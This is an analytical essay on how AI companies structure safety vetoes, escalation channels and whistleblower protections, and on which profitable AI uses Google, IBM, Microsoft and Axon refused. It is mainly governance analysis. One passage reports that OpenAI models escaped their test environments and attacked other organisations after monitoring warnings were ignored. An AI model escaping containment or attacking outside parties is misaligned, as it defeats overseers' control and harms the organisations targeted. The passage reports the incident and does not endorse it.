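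The fullest press account of the procedure is Bu's (卜) *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team argues that it has trained the model to behave well, contained it securely and set up adequate monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

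The dissent report may be the most useful part. Senior reviewers have little time, and without the report they would know mostly what the training team chose to tell them. It also gives a reviewer who wants to object something specific to cite. Its value depends on who writes it, because a colleague who hopes to join the training team next year has a reason to find only minor problems.

OpenAI also wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, including when the reviewer is busy or absent.

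The senior leaders responsible for a training run would answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives them a personal reason to care about safety, but their reviews presumably also reward finishing models. If a late model hurts a leader's review more than a weak safety case does, not much will change. Leaders who expect blame for incidents also have a reason to avoid labeling a small one as an incident. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, names the head of research and the research vice-president among these accountable leaders. Both are candidates to hold one of the vetoes, so that veto may belong to someone who wants the run to succeed.

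OpenAI described the guidelines as recommendations that it was putting into practice and expected to revise. They concern training runs, so they do not give the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases, the power to block a release.

### What three vetoes are worth

Suppose three reviewers examine every project independently, and any one of them can veto it. Each objects to a harmful project with probability 0.6 and to a harmless one with probability 0.1. A harmful project passes only when all three fail to object, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. But the reviewers also block 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1% of harmless projects.

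| Rule | Harmful projects that pass | Harmless projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| A majority must object | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| One reviewer decides alone | 40% | 10% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful project than to block a harmless one. If a company considers 100 projects and 10 are harmful, individual vetoes let through about 0.6 harmful projects and block about 24 harmless ones, while a majority rule lets through 3.5 harmful projects and blocks 2.5 harmless ones. Switching from a majority rule to individual vetoes therefore stops about 2.9 more harmful projects and blocks about 22 more harmless ones, or between seven and eight harmless projects for each harmful one. That is a bad trade for a photo filter but probably a very good one for a model that could help someone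 make a biological weapon. A company could sensibly use majority votes for ordinary products and individual vetoes for those that pose catastrophic risks.

All these numbers depend on the reviewers being independent. If all three follow the same boss, they object together or not at all. Harmful projects then pass 40% of the time under any of the voting rules, as if one person had decided alone. If the boss wants the launch and objects to only 30% of harmful projects, 70% pass, so the three reviewers do worse than one independent reviewer, who would let 40% pass.

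OpenAI's 2026 change to its reporting lines raises this problem. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, Mia Glaese, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Glaese also led alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, according to Gizmodo. Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

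If those reporting lines still held when OpenAI published its guidelines, the head of safety would review a training run alongside either her boss or her boss's boss. If she always agreed with that person and the chief scientist decided independently, the three vetoes would work like two, and harmful runs would pass 16% of the time instead of 6.4%. But she might not always agree. With a written veto, she could refuse to sign, and her refusal would be on record.

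There is a reasonable case for the merger. Chen said that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. Safety staff who work inside the research department may hear about a problem weeks earlier. If this raised each reviewer's chance of catching a harmful run from 60% to 80%, two effective vetoes would let through 4% of harmful runs, compared with 6.4% for three independent vetoes at the lower rate. A single effective veto would let through 20%. The merger therefore helps only if reviewers learn enough to make up for the independence they lose, and outsiders have no data on how much they learn or how much independence they lose.

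### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and explained that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, by then described as head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of that update.

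Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether people spread out in this way are still a team. OpenAI's May framework listed a head of preparedness among the officials who could propose changes to it, but the spokesperson's statement did not mention anyone in that post.

Constantin worried that no single team "now holds the whole picture". This matters because some risks cross subjects. OpenAI warned in the Preparedness Framework that a model good at both hacking and working alone for long periods could get around the company's safeguards against every other risk. Specialists in separate teams might each see only one of those two abilities. Jain could connect them, but she would be doing it on top of running everything else in safety.

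Reviewers also need staff who will tell them bad news. By 9 October, less than two weeks after publishing its guidelines, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintained that they had acted within the norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't judge the dismissals. But fear would weaken the vetoes whoever was right. If reviewers heard less and objected to only 40% of harmful projects, three independent vetoes would let through 21.6% of them.

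### Designing a board that can block

A company that doesn't want its reviewers to report to the same boss could give the job to a separate ethics board. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. They describe options for each but do not recommend a single design.

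Who sits on a review body affects how much authority it has. Google Cloud's internal committees could turn down a deal, but their members were Google employees. An outside board is more independent but usually knows less, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms it may have formal authority and very little real authority. A dispute over membership can also end a board before it decides anything. Google announced an outside AI council in March 2019 and dissolved it in early April, after employees protested against one of its members.

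Meta went furthest on legal structure with its Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company should have removed particular posts. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust and has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts, but treats its policy recommendations as advice. An AI company could copy this by making a board's decisions binding on whether to release a particular model and advisory on everything else. This would be harder to do well, because a board can read a disputed post in a minute but may need weeks and specialist staff to judge a model.

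Companies can easily promise resources and then not deliver them. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. The team never got the computing power the company had promised, according to Fortune reporting cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. A board with a binding vote could end up in the same position if the company controlled its budget and its access to models.

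### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had broad formal authority. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Within days, Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them believed in Altman, and many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. On 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and three of those four directors left the board.

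The directors had the right to decide, but they couldn't make employees stay. They also gave the public and most employees very little explanation, which made it hard to win support. A board with a documented reason, such as a failed safety test, might have done better. The episode is only indirect evidence about vetoes over projects, because the directors were not trying to block a particular product.

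Altman's position became stronger afterwards. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that his allies had filled the board and that the independent inquiry into the allegations against him never produced a written report. It also described an older limit on the board's power. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted OpenAI to promise to stop competing with, and instead help, any rival that came closer to building human-level AI safely. As Microsoft's 2019 investment closed, Amodei discovered that OpenAI had given Microsoft a veto over any merger with such a rival, which meant an investor could block one of the company's most important safety promises.

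Since 2023, the board's most visible use of its power has been the delays that Kolter described, a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. The dismissal forced every employee to choose a side within a weekend. Another month of tests on one model demands far less of employees, which may be why Kolter's committee met no pushback.

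## How does an objection reach someone who can stop the project?

The people who first notice a problem are often engineers, testers or salespeople who can't stop the project. Their objection has to go through several colleagues, any of whom may decide it isn't worth passing on. If each of four people passes on 80% of the serious concerns they receive, only about 41% (0.8⁴) reach the committee that can veto the project. A company can improve on this by deciding in advance who must report what, who sorts the reports, and what happens to the project while a concern is under review.

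### Microsoft's path from a form to the senior leadership

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training unit for other organisations, has the fullest account of how an objection moves through the company, although some of the committees in it may have since been renamed. Employees report sensitive uses through a central online tool. They report a project because of its type of use, such as software that could deny somebody a loan or a home, so they don't have to claim that the project is wrong. This makes reporting easier for a salesperson who wants the deal to go through, and less awkward for an engineer who would otherwise have to accuse colleagues of wrongdoing.

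The tool sends the case to a local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who explains AI policy to colleagues and connects them with the central reviewers. The Champ works with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team to gather the facts and look for earlier decisions on similar cases. If those don't settle the matter, the Champ presents the case to a working group of experts. The case can then go to the Aether Committee, which advises Microsoft's leaders on AI ethics. The Senior Leadership Team decides cases that are both new and high-impact.

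Microsoft gives the example of a law enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses, and they went to the working group. The group rejected the use at traffic stops because it thought the technology and the rules around it were too immature to prevent harm when the system made mistakes. It allowed a trial version inside the prison, provided that people kept control of the system and the agency trained its staff. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

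Microsoft explained the problem with traffic stops to the agency, which dropped the idea. In what may be the same case, a California police department wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, and Biometric Update called Microsoft's answer a veto.

Ordinary generative AI products go through a more automated process. Microsoft now has employees answer a small set of factual questions, and their answers determine which requirements apply. A question like "does the product remember earlier conversations?" is harder to fudge than "how risky is the product?" because a reviewer can check the answer. A wrong answer could still result in too little scrutiny, and Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such errors.

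### Does silence count as approval?

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, which the company released in 2022 and has since reworked, required product teams to assess a system's impact and get every necessary approval before starting development. A team couldn't start just because nobody had objected. Teams also had to review the assessment at least once a year, whenever they added a new use, and before each new stage of release.

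The rule for sensitive uses was looser. The team had to report the system to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements from the review. But the rule gave the Office no deadline and left unclear whether work had to stop until the Office answered.

Missing a target didn't automatically stop a release either. If a system fell short of the team's own release criteria for human oversight, the team had to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until the team could close it. That is sensible for a minor defect, but it could also let a team launch with a serious one by promising to fix it later.

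The rule on silence matters most when reviewers are short of time. Suppose a review office receives 10 cases a week and can decide 8. If every project has to wait for an answer, the backlog grows by 2 a week. After 20 weeks, a new case joins a queue of 40 and waits five weeks. If silence counts as approval after a fixed period, the queue eventually stops growing, but 2 cases in every 10 then go ahead without a review. A company could treat silence as approval only for minor cases and automatically pass any late sensitive case to a more senior person, who would at least learn that the office needs more reviewers.

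OpenAI has set firm deadlines, but for a different purpose. In September 2026 it announced a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case of a model misbehaving, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Safety and alignment teams then sort the cases into three tracks:

- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within 6 business days.
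- It publishes a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- It takes longer over complex cases, which generally involve other organisations.

Employees who want OpenAI to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them. But the disclosure deadlines only determine when the public hears about an incident, and legal or security obligations can extend them. As Fried and Sabin describe it, the procedure doesn't require anybody to pause the model, so a risky test could continue for all 12 days without violating the procedure. OpenAI's proposal to pause a training run automatically when nobody acknowledges an alert is a better rule for urgent dangers, because the run stops unless somebody acts.

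### What 450 reviews can't show

Microsoft conducted about 450 sensitive-use reviews in the year to June 2026, or nearly two per working day, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten per working day. The sensitive-use team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, so the latest year's pace was nearly double the earlier average. These numbers are good evidence that employees use the process and that Microsoft keeps it for more than publicity.

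Microsoft has said that it advised teams not to proceed with some projects, but it does not say how many of these reviews ended in refusal. It does report that nearly 21% of the custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% were for financial services.

Two invented companies could both truthfully report 450 reviews:

| Outcome | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as proposed | 430 | 90 |
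| Approved with added requirements | 20 | 300 |
| Withdrawn by the team or the customer | 0 | 45 |
| Refused | 0 | 15 |

Company A's reviewers changed 20 projects, and Company B's reviewers may have changed or stopped as many as 360. Microsoft is probably closer to B than to A, because its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains that sensitive-use reviews end in requirements that often go beyond the normal ones. For example, Microsoft had to leave a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports off by default, and a radiologist has to approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. But the products whose sensitive-use reviews Microsoft describes at length, including that tool and Copilot Health, all reached at least some users, so they provide little evidence about whether the process can stop a launch.

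A refusal count would help, but readers would need to know how Microsoft counted. The police agency proposed three uses in one request, which Microsoft could record as one refusal and two approvals, or as a single approval with restrictions. Since the agency itself dropped the traffic-stop use, Microsoft could even record that part as a withdrawal. A low refusal rate might also be good news, if salespeople had learned which deals the reviewers would reject and stopped proposing them. The most useful figure would be the number of refusals that senior leaders later reversed, because it would show whether those leaders upheld reviewers' objections.

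### Where concerns stall

Researchers who interviewed staff found that many concerns stall well before they reach a committee. Some go unspoken because the person who could raise them doesn't think it's their job. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their responsibility or their power to address. They were building one component that somebody else would put into a product, so they assumed that person would consider the harm. If each team fills out a form about only its own component, the company can miss a danger that appears only when another team combines the parts.

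Other concerns enter the company's system, but nobody is responsible for handling them. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. They found that responsible AI work often didn't get done because roles were unclear, and that employees' incentives conflicted with their company's stated mission. Organisations commonly acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. An employee who raises a problem before launch, when it is cheapest to fix, has no such pressure to point to.

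Specialist ethics staff don't fully solve this problem. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues interviewed roughly two dozen people whose work included bringing AI ethics into technology companies' products. The paper describes three main obstacles. Companies put product launches ahead of ethics. They rewarded progress on metrics, but ethical improvements were hard to measure. They also reorganised often, which broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. An objector might spend six months persuading a product manager whom the company then moves to another team.

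Because of these obstacles, raising an ethical issue depended heavily on individuals, who took a personal risk by doing so. Ali and colleagues found that the risk was especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds. A person who delays a launch may get a reputation for being difficult, and has nothing to put in a performance review because the harm they prevented never happened.

Engineers, who are often better paid and harder to replace, also struggled to act on their concerns. In *It's About Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people, across five continents. Their concerns ranged from bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance, privacy and advertising. An engineer can fix a bug without asking anyone, but stopping a military contract requires agreement from people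 who expect to profit from it. Company incentives and the engineers' insecure positions limited what they could do. Someone whose work visa depends on the job risks far more by objecting than a colleague with savings and other job offers. Widder and colleagues concluded that companies and researchers should help engineers build collective power, since many could already recognise an ethical problem but couldn't resolve it.

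These studies show how objections fail, but not how often. People with a frustrating story may be more willing to talk to a researcher, and concerns that a manager fixed quickly are easy to forget. Newer evidence is limited too, since Chappidi and Singh's 2026 survey was small. A company could get better evidence by following 100 objections from the day staff raise them and recording how each one ends.

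### The two warnings at OpenAI

A concern can reach top executives and still change nothing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shorter version of the same story. Months after the warnings, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations.

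According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the Times story, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster. The reply doesn't explain why the executives put the schedule first.

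The public doesn't know exactly what monitoring the employees asked for, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have prevented the attacks. It is also unclear whether reviewing those tests was the employees' job, so this may not have been an override. But the warning did reach people who could have delayed the tests, so lack of access to decision-makers doesn't explain the failure. The warning seems to have arrived as an email that the executives could answer with a sentence about the schedule. If it had opened a formal case, the tests could not have gone ahead until somebody accepted the risk in writing.

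AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had for years taken related worries about weak security to top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees objected, for example, that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some thought that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories.

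In August 2026, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The company made this change after its models had attacked other organisations, not when staff first complained, and that timing fits what Rakova and colleagues found elsewhere.

### Channels outside the management line

An employee whose manager blocks an objection needs another way to reach someone who can stop the project. A second channel can help even if it misses most concerns. In the example where 41% of concerns get through four people, adding an independent channel that carries 30% would raise the share reaching the top to about 59%.

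The simplest route is an anonymous reporting line. Microsoft has one for employees, and in the year to June 2026 it updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Anonymity works best when many people could have written the report. If only three engineers know that a test has no monitoring, their manager can probably guess which of them complained. Anonymous reporters are also harder to question, so investigators may close a case that one more technical detail would have proved.

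Employees who can go directly to the board bypass the executives, but directors have little time and often ask those same executives for an explanation. At Microsoft, the leaders of the responsible AI programme regularly brief a board committee. This keeps directors informed, but it doesn't give an engineer who disagrees with those leaders a way to reach the board. According to AsiaOne's sources, OpenAI employees reached the board with their security concerns, and some still concluded that management had other priorities.

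Contact with directors may not protect an employee either. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had discussed this work with board members and senior executives and believed they supported it. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that the three were dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so this was not a straightforward case of punishment for an objection. Even so, employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

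California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers who report concerns. It applies to companies that develop models trained with very large amounts of computing power. These companies may not punish a covered employee for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate it, and they may not use contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

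The protection is narrow in three ways. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who learns of a dangerous contract would have to rely on other laws. Second, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Third, the act doesn't protect employees who go to the press. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs had asked companies, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

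The part about breaking the act is useful because large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee on the safety staff who sees the company skip a test that its framework requires can therefore report a breach of the law without showing that the missing test could have led to 50 deaths. This gives companies' written limits more force, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the frameworks vague.

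Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses. If their jobs and their concern qualified, this channel would have been a stronger route for the two OpenAI employees than an email, because executives could not have kept the report from the board indefinitely. But the directors might not have seen it for three months, and the tests would probably have been over by then. The act also doesn't require a company to stop a project while it investigates, so an employee with an urgent concern still needs someone inside the company who can pause the work that day.

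## Which profitable AI uses have companies refused, and did the refusals last?

Some objections reach people who can stop a project, and sometimes those people stop it. The best-documented refusals, leaving aside AI labs' unreleased models and disputes with military customers, come from five companies: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Motorola Solutions and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

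### Google Cloud and credit scoring

In 2020, Google Cloud turned down a financial firm's lending project, giving up a foothold in a market that it expected to be worth billions of dollars a year. Google was well placed to compete there because Deutsche Bank, HSBC and BNY Mellon were already clients and it had built tools for banks, such as software that spots abnormal transactions.

A committee known inside Google as Lemonaid made the decision. It reviews custom systems that a particular customer wants Google to build, according to *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022). A sister committee, Iced Tea, reviews general building blocks that many customers could use. Lemonaid discussed the lending proposal for weeks before its unanimous vote in October.

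It had already rejected three similar proposals, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. It then barred all such deals until research on bias caught up. According to Reuters, the policy for staff read, "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions."

Google Cloud now earns money from companies that use AI in lending. Its customer story *Oper Credits* describes a Belgian mortgage-software company that uses Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, and was planning to automate credit decisions. Silvr, a French company that finances small businesses, used Vertex AI to sort applicants' transactions and reach financing decisions faster, according to the case study *Silvr achieves 600x faster credit application analysis*. In March 2026, the credit bureau TransUnion announced an assistant built on Google's Gemini models that lets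 lenders request credit analyses in plain language (FF News, *TransUnion Advances AI-Driven Credit Intelligence with Google Cloud*, 2026). Google Cloud's head of financial services praised the work, according to IT Digest.

These cases don't prove that Google broke its policy. Silvr's tool sorts transactions and doesn't score people, TransUnion's assistant helps analysts, and Oper Credits had only announced a plan. In all three cases, the customer built the credit product and Google supplied general-purpose tools. Google doesn't appear to have announced an end to the 2020 bar, so it may still refuse to build a credit-scoring model for a bank.

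But the ban now does much less to prevent the harm that worried the committee. A biased lending model hurts the same applicants whether Google's engineers build it or a customer builds it on Google's platform. Lemonaid reviews custom projects, so it might never learn about a lender that needs no custom work from Google.

The revenue Google gives up by refusing is also small compared with Google Cloud's total. The unit's revenue reached $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Payment Expert, 2026), a rate of about $99 billion a year. If credit scoring were a $3 billion market and Google could win a fifth of it, the bar would cost Google Cloud about 0.6% of its annual revenue. Google probably faces more pressure to drop the bar than a loss of that size would create, because Google Cloud now sells a package of AI products for financial companies, and a bank that can't use the package for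 lending may take all its business elsewhere.

### Google and the reading of emotions

In 2020, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new emotion-reading services across the company. The cloud unit's Iced Tea review committee then blocked a plan to add 13 emotions to Google's photo-sorting service. Google has not said what it might have earned from the addition.

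Google's review process works partly by precedent, and the company compares it to case law. According to Google's summary of the process, reviewers look to earlier decisions, senior executives decide cases that might affect several products, and each decision can become a new precedent. A general ruling therefore saves the company from debating the same question for every product.

The cloud unit also turned away a customer that wanted to use breathing rate and tone of voice to measure the stress of callers to a support line. Andrew Moore, who then ran the unit's AI work, told Kahn that the danger of racial or ethnic bias was too great.

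Google's refusal to add new emotions seems to have lasted, at least in this service. The sample code in Google Cloud's *偵測圖片中的臉孔和臉部特徵*, the Chinese-language edition of its guide to detecting faces, still returns scores for only the original four emotions. Managers said in 2021 that they might soon replace those four with neutral descriptions of movements such as frowning, but they haven't. Withdrawing a feature is harder than refusing to add one, because customers have already built software that depends on it.

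General-purpose models weaken this refusal, as they do the one on credit. A customer can show a chatbot a photograph and ask whether the person looks embarrassed, even if Google never launches a product that detects embarrassment.

### Google, IBM and face recognition

In 2018 Google decided not to sell a general-purpose face recognition service. It gave no figure for the lost revenue, but its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) acknowledges that it held the service back "despite potential business opportunities". The decision came from the company's new review process, which had handled more than 100 cases by the end of that year, according to VentureBeat. Google called this holding off, which suggests a delay, but three years later it still stood by the decision and used it as a precedent for other cases.

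An IBM board of about 20 department leaders, co-chaired by chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, declined one client's request for fever-spotting software. The board preferred manual checks, partly because with those nobody would keep photographs for an AI database. IBM never disclosed what the job was worth.

IBM then made this refusal much broader by discontinuing its face recognition service. But in 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £54.7 million with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM replied that it still sold no general-purpose face recognition, and that the system couldn't process the video needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

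Both statements can be true, because "general-purpose" describes a product that anybody can buy and adapt, not a system that IBM builds for one government. Google's bar on credit scoring, by contrast, seems to cover custom work but not general tools.

### Microsoft's voice-copying tool

Microsoft restricted Custom Neural Voice rather than refusing to sell it, so its case shows whether restrictions last. A panel that included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering spent more than two years on the decision. Microsoft hasn't published the product's revenue, but customers include the telecoms company AT&T.

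Microsoft approved its voice-copying tool for a limited set of customers and uses. Biometric Update reported in 2023, two years after the full release, that applicants had to choose from a list of acceptable uses and accept special terms. Microsoft had also added technical checks that the speaker was taking part, which makes it harder to copy a voice from a stolen recording.

These restrictions were probably easier to keep than a ban. AT&T could still buy the product, so the sales team lost only the customers who couldn't prove consent or wanted it for an unacceptable use. The two-year delay may have cost Microsoft more than the restrictions did.

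### Axon and face recognition on body cameras

Axon had a clear commercial reason to put face recognition on its cameras. NPR reported in 2018 that cameras were getting cheaper and the market more competitive, so Axon was turning to selling police forces software subscriptions. Real-time face recognition could help sell those subscriptions.

Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, made the decision on the advice of an outside AI ethics board that the company had set up in April 2018. After a year of meetings and research, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and performed unequally across races and genders. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products at all, and the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* records that Axon agreed.

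Smith's public wording in June 2019 was narrower. Complex quoted him as saying that Axon would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". This ruled out only selling, and Smith said openly that research would continue. Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* noted at the time that the company hadn't ruled out using the technology later.

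Axon also gave up little when Smith, its chief executive, announced the refusal, because he didn't think the product would work. A year earlier, he had told investors that face recognition was not yet accurate enough for police to act on, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*.

In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described the trial as "early-stage field research", not a launch. Smith argued that the technology had become much more accurate, oversight was clearer and police still wanted it.

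About 50 officers wore the cameras, which searched for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous and 724 with serious warrants, according to Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Officers didn't see matches during the trial, because trained staff reviewed them later. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, a problem similar to the one that led to the refusal in 2019.

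A conditional refusal should end when its condition is met, so the trial doesn't prove that Axon broke its word. But outsiders can't check whether Axon has met the condition. Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of the ethics board, asked Axon to publish the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy. Smith promised a "very low tolerance for misidentification" but gave no number. "Very low" could describe an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If the cameras scanned 2,000 faces a day, the first rate would wrongly flag two people a day and the second would wrongly flag one person every 50 days.

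Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported in April 2026 that a fault had stopped the trial's face matching for a week and that police had asked for three more weeks. Police still had to report on the results before taking any further step. In October 2026, Axon (2026) announced a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announced features did not include face recognition, but Axon said the extra power would support AI tools it had yet to develop.

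Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told the Associated Press that it could also add face recognition to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively, because of its ethical principles. It didn't say who had made that decision and didn't rule out changing it. This is one of the few refusals of this kind that a company made public in 2025 or 2026. It may already have lost Motorola business, since Axon had recently beaten it to a contract with Canada's national police.

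### Axon's Taser drone

The same ethics board had less success with a drone that could fire a Taser. Axon hadn't published an estimate of the market's size, but Smith hoped to place the drones in schools and other public buildings across the United States. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep them from firing a gun. After a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced the much larger school plan, which the board had never evaluated.

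Friedman told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board before going public, as the board's operating principles required. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned within days. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) objected that the plan relied on constant camera surveillance and had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. The members had always known they were only advisers, but they recalled decisions they had influenced, including Axon's withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media sites.

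Axon paused its Taser drone project on the day nine members of its ethics board resigned. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes Axon's CEO, Rick Smith, as saying that the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation". The resignations stopped the project, at least for a time, after the board's vote had failed to do so, but the members could use that leverage only once.

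By the year after the pause, Smith was again promoting drones for police and announcing partnerships with drone makers, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. Axon also bought a company that makes military drones. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Axon agreed in November 2026 to a $1.2 billion deal to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. Axon promotes these drones as a way to answer urgent calls faster. Arming them would be a separate decision, but Axon will be in a much better position to sell armed drones if it ever makes that decision.

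Axon's pause kept its own drones out of schools, but another company has moved into the business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Campus Guardian Angel had planned pilots for autumn 2026 in schools in Georgia and Florida, with drones that can crash into an attacker or fire irritants.

### Which refusals lasted?

| Use | Money at stake | Who decided | Form of the decision | Latest known position |
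|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring (Google, 2020) | Share of a market worth billions a year | Committee of about 20 | Bar on all such deals until research on bias catches up | No announced end, but customers build credit tools on Google's platform |
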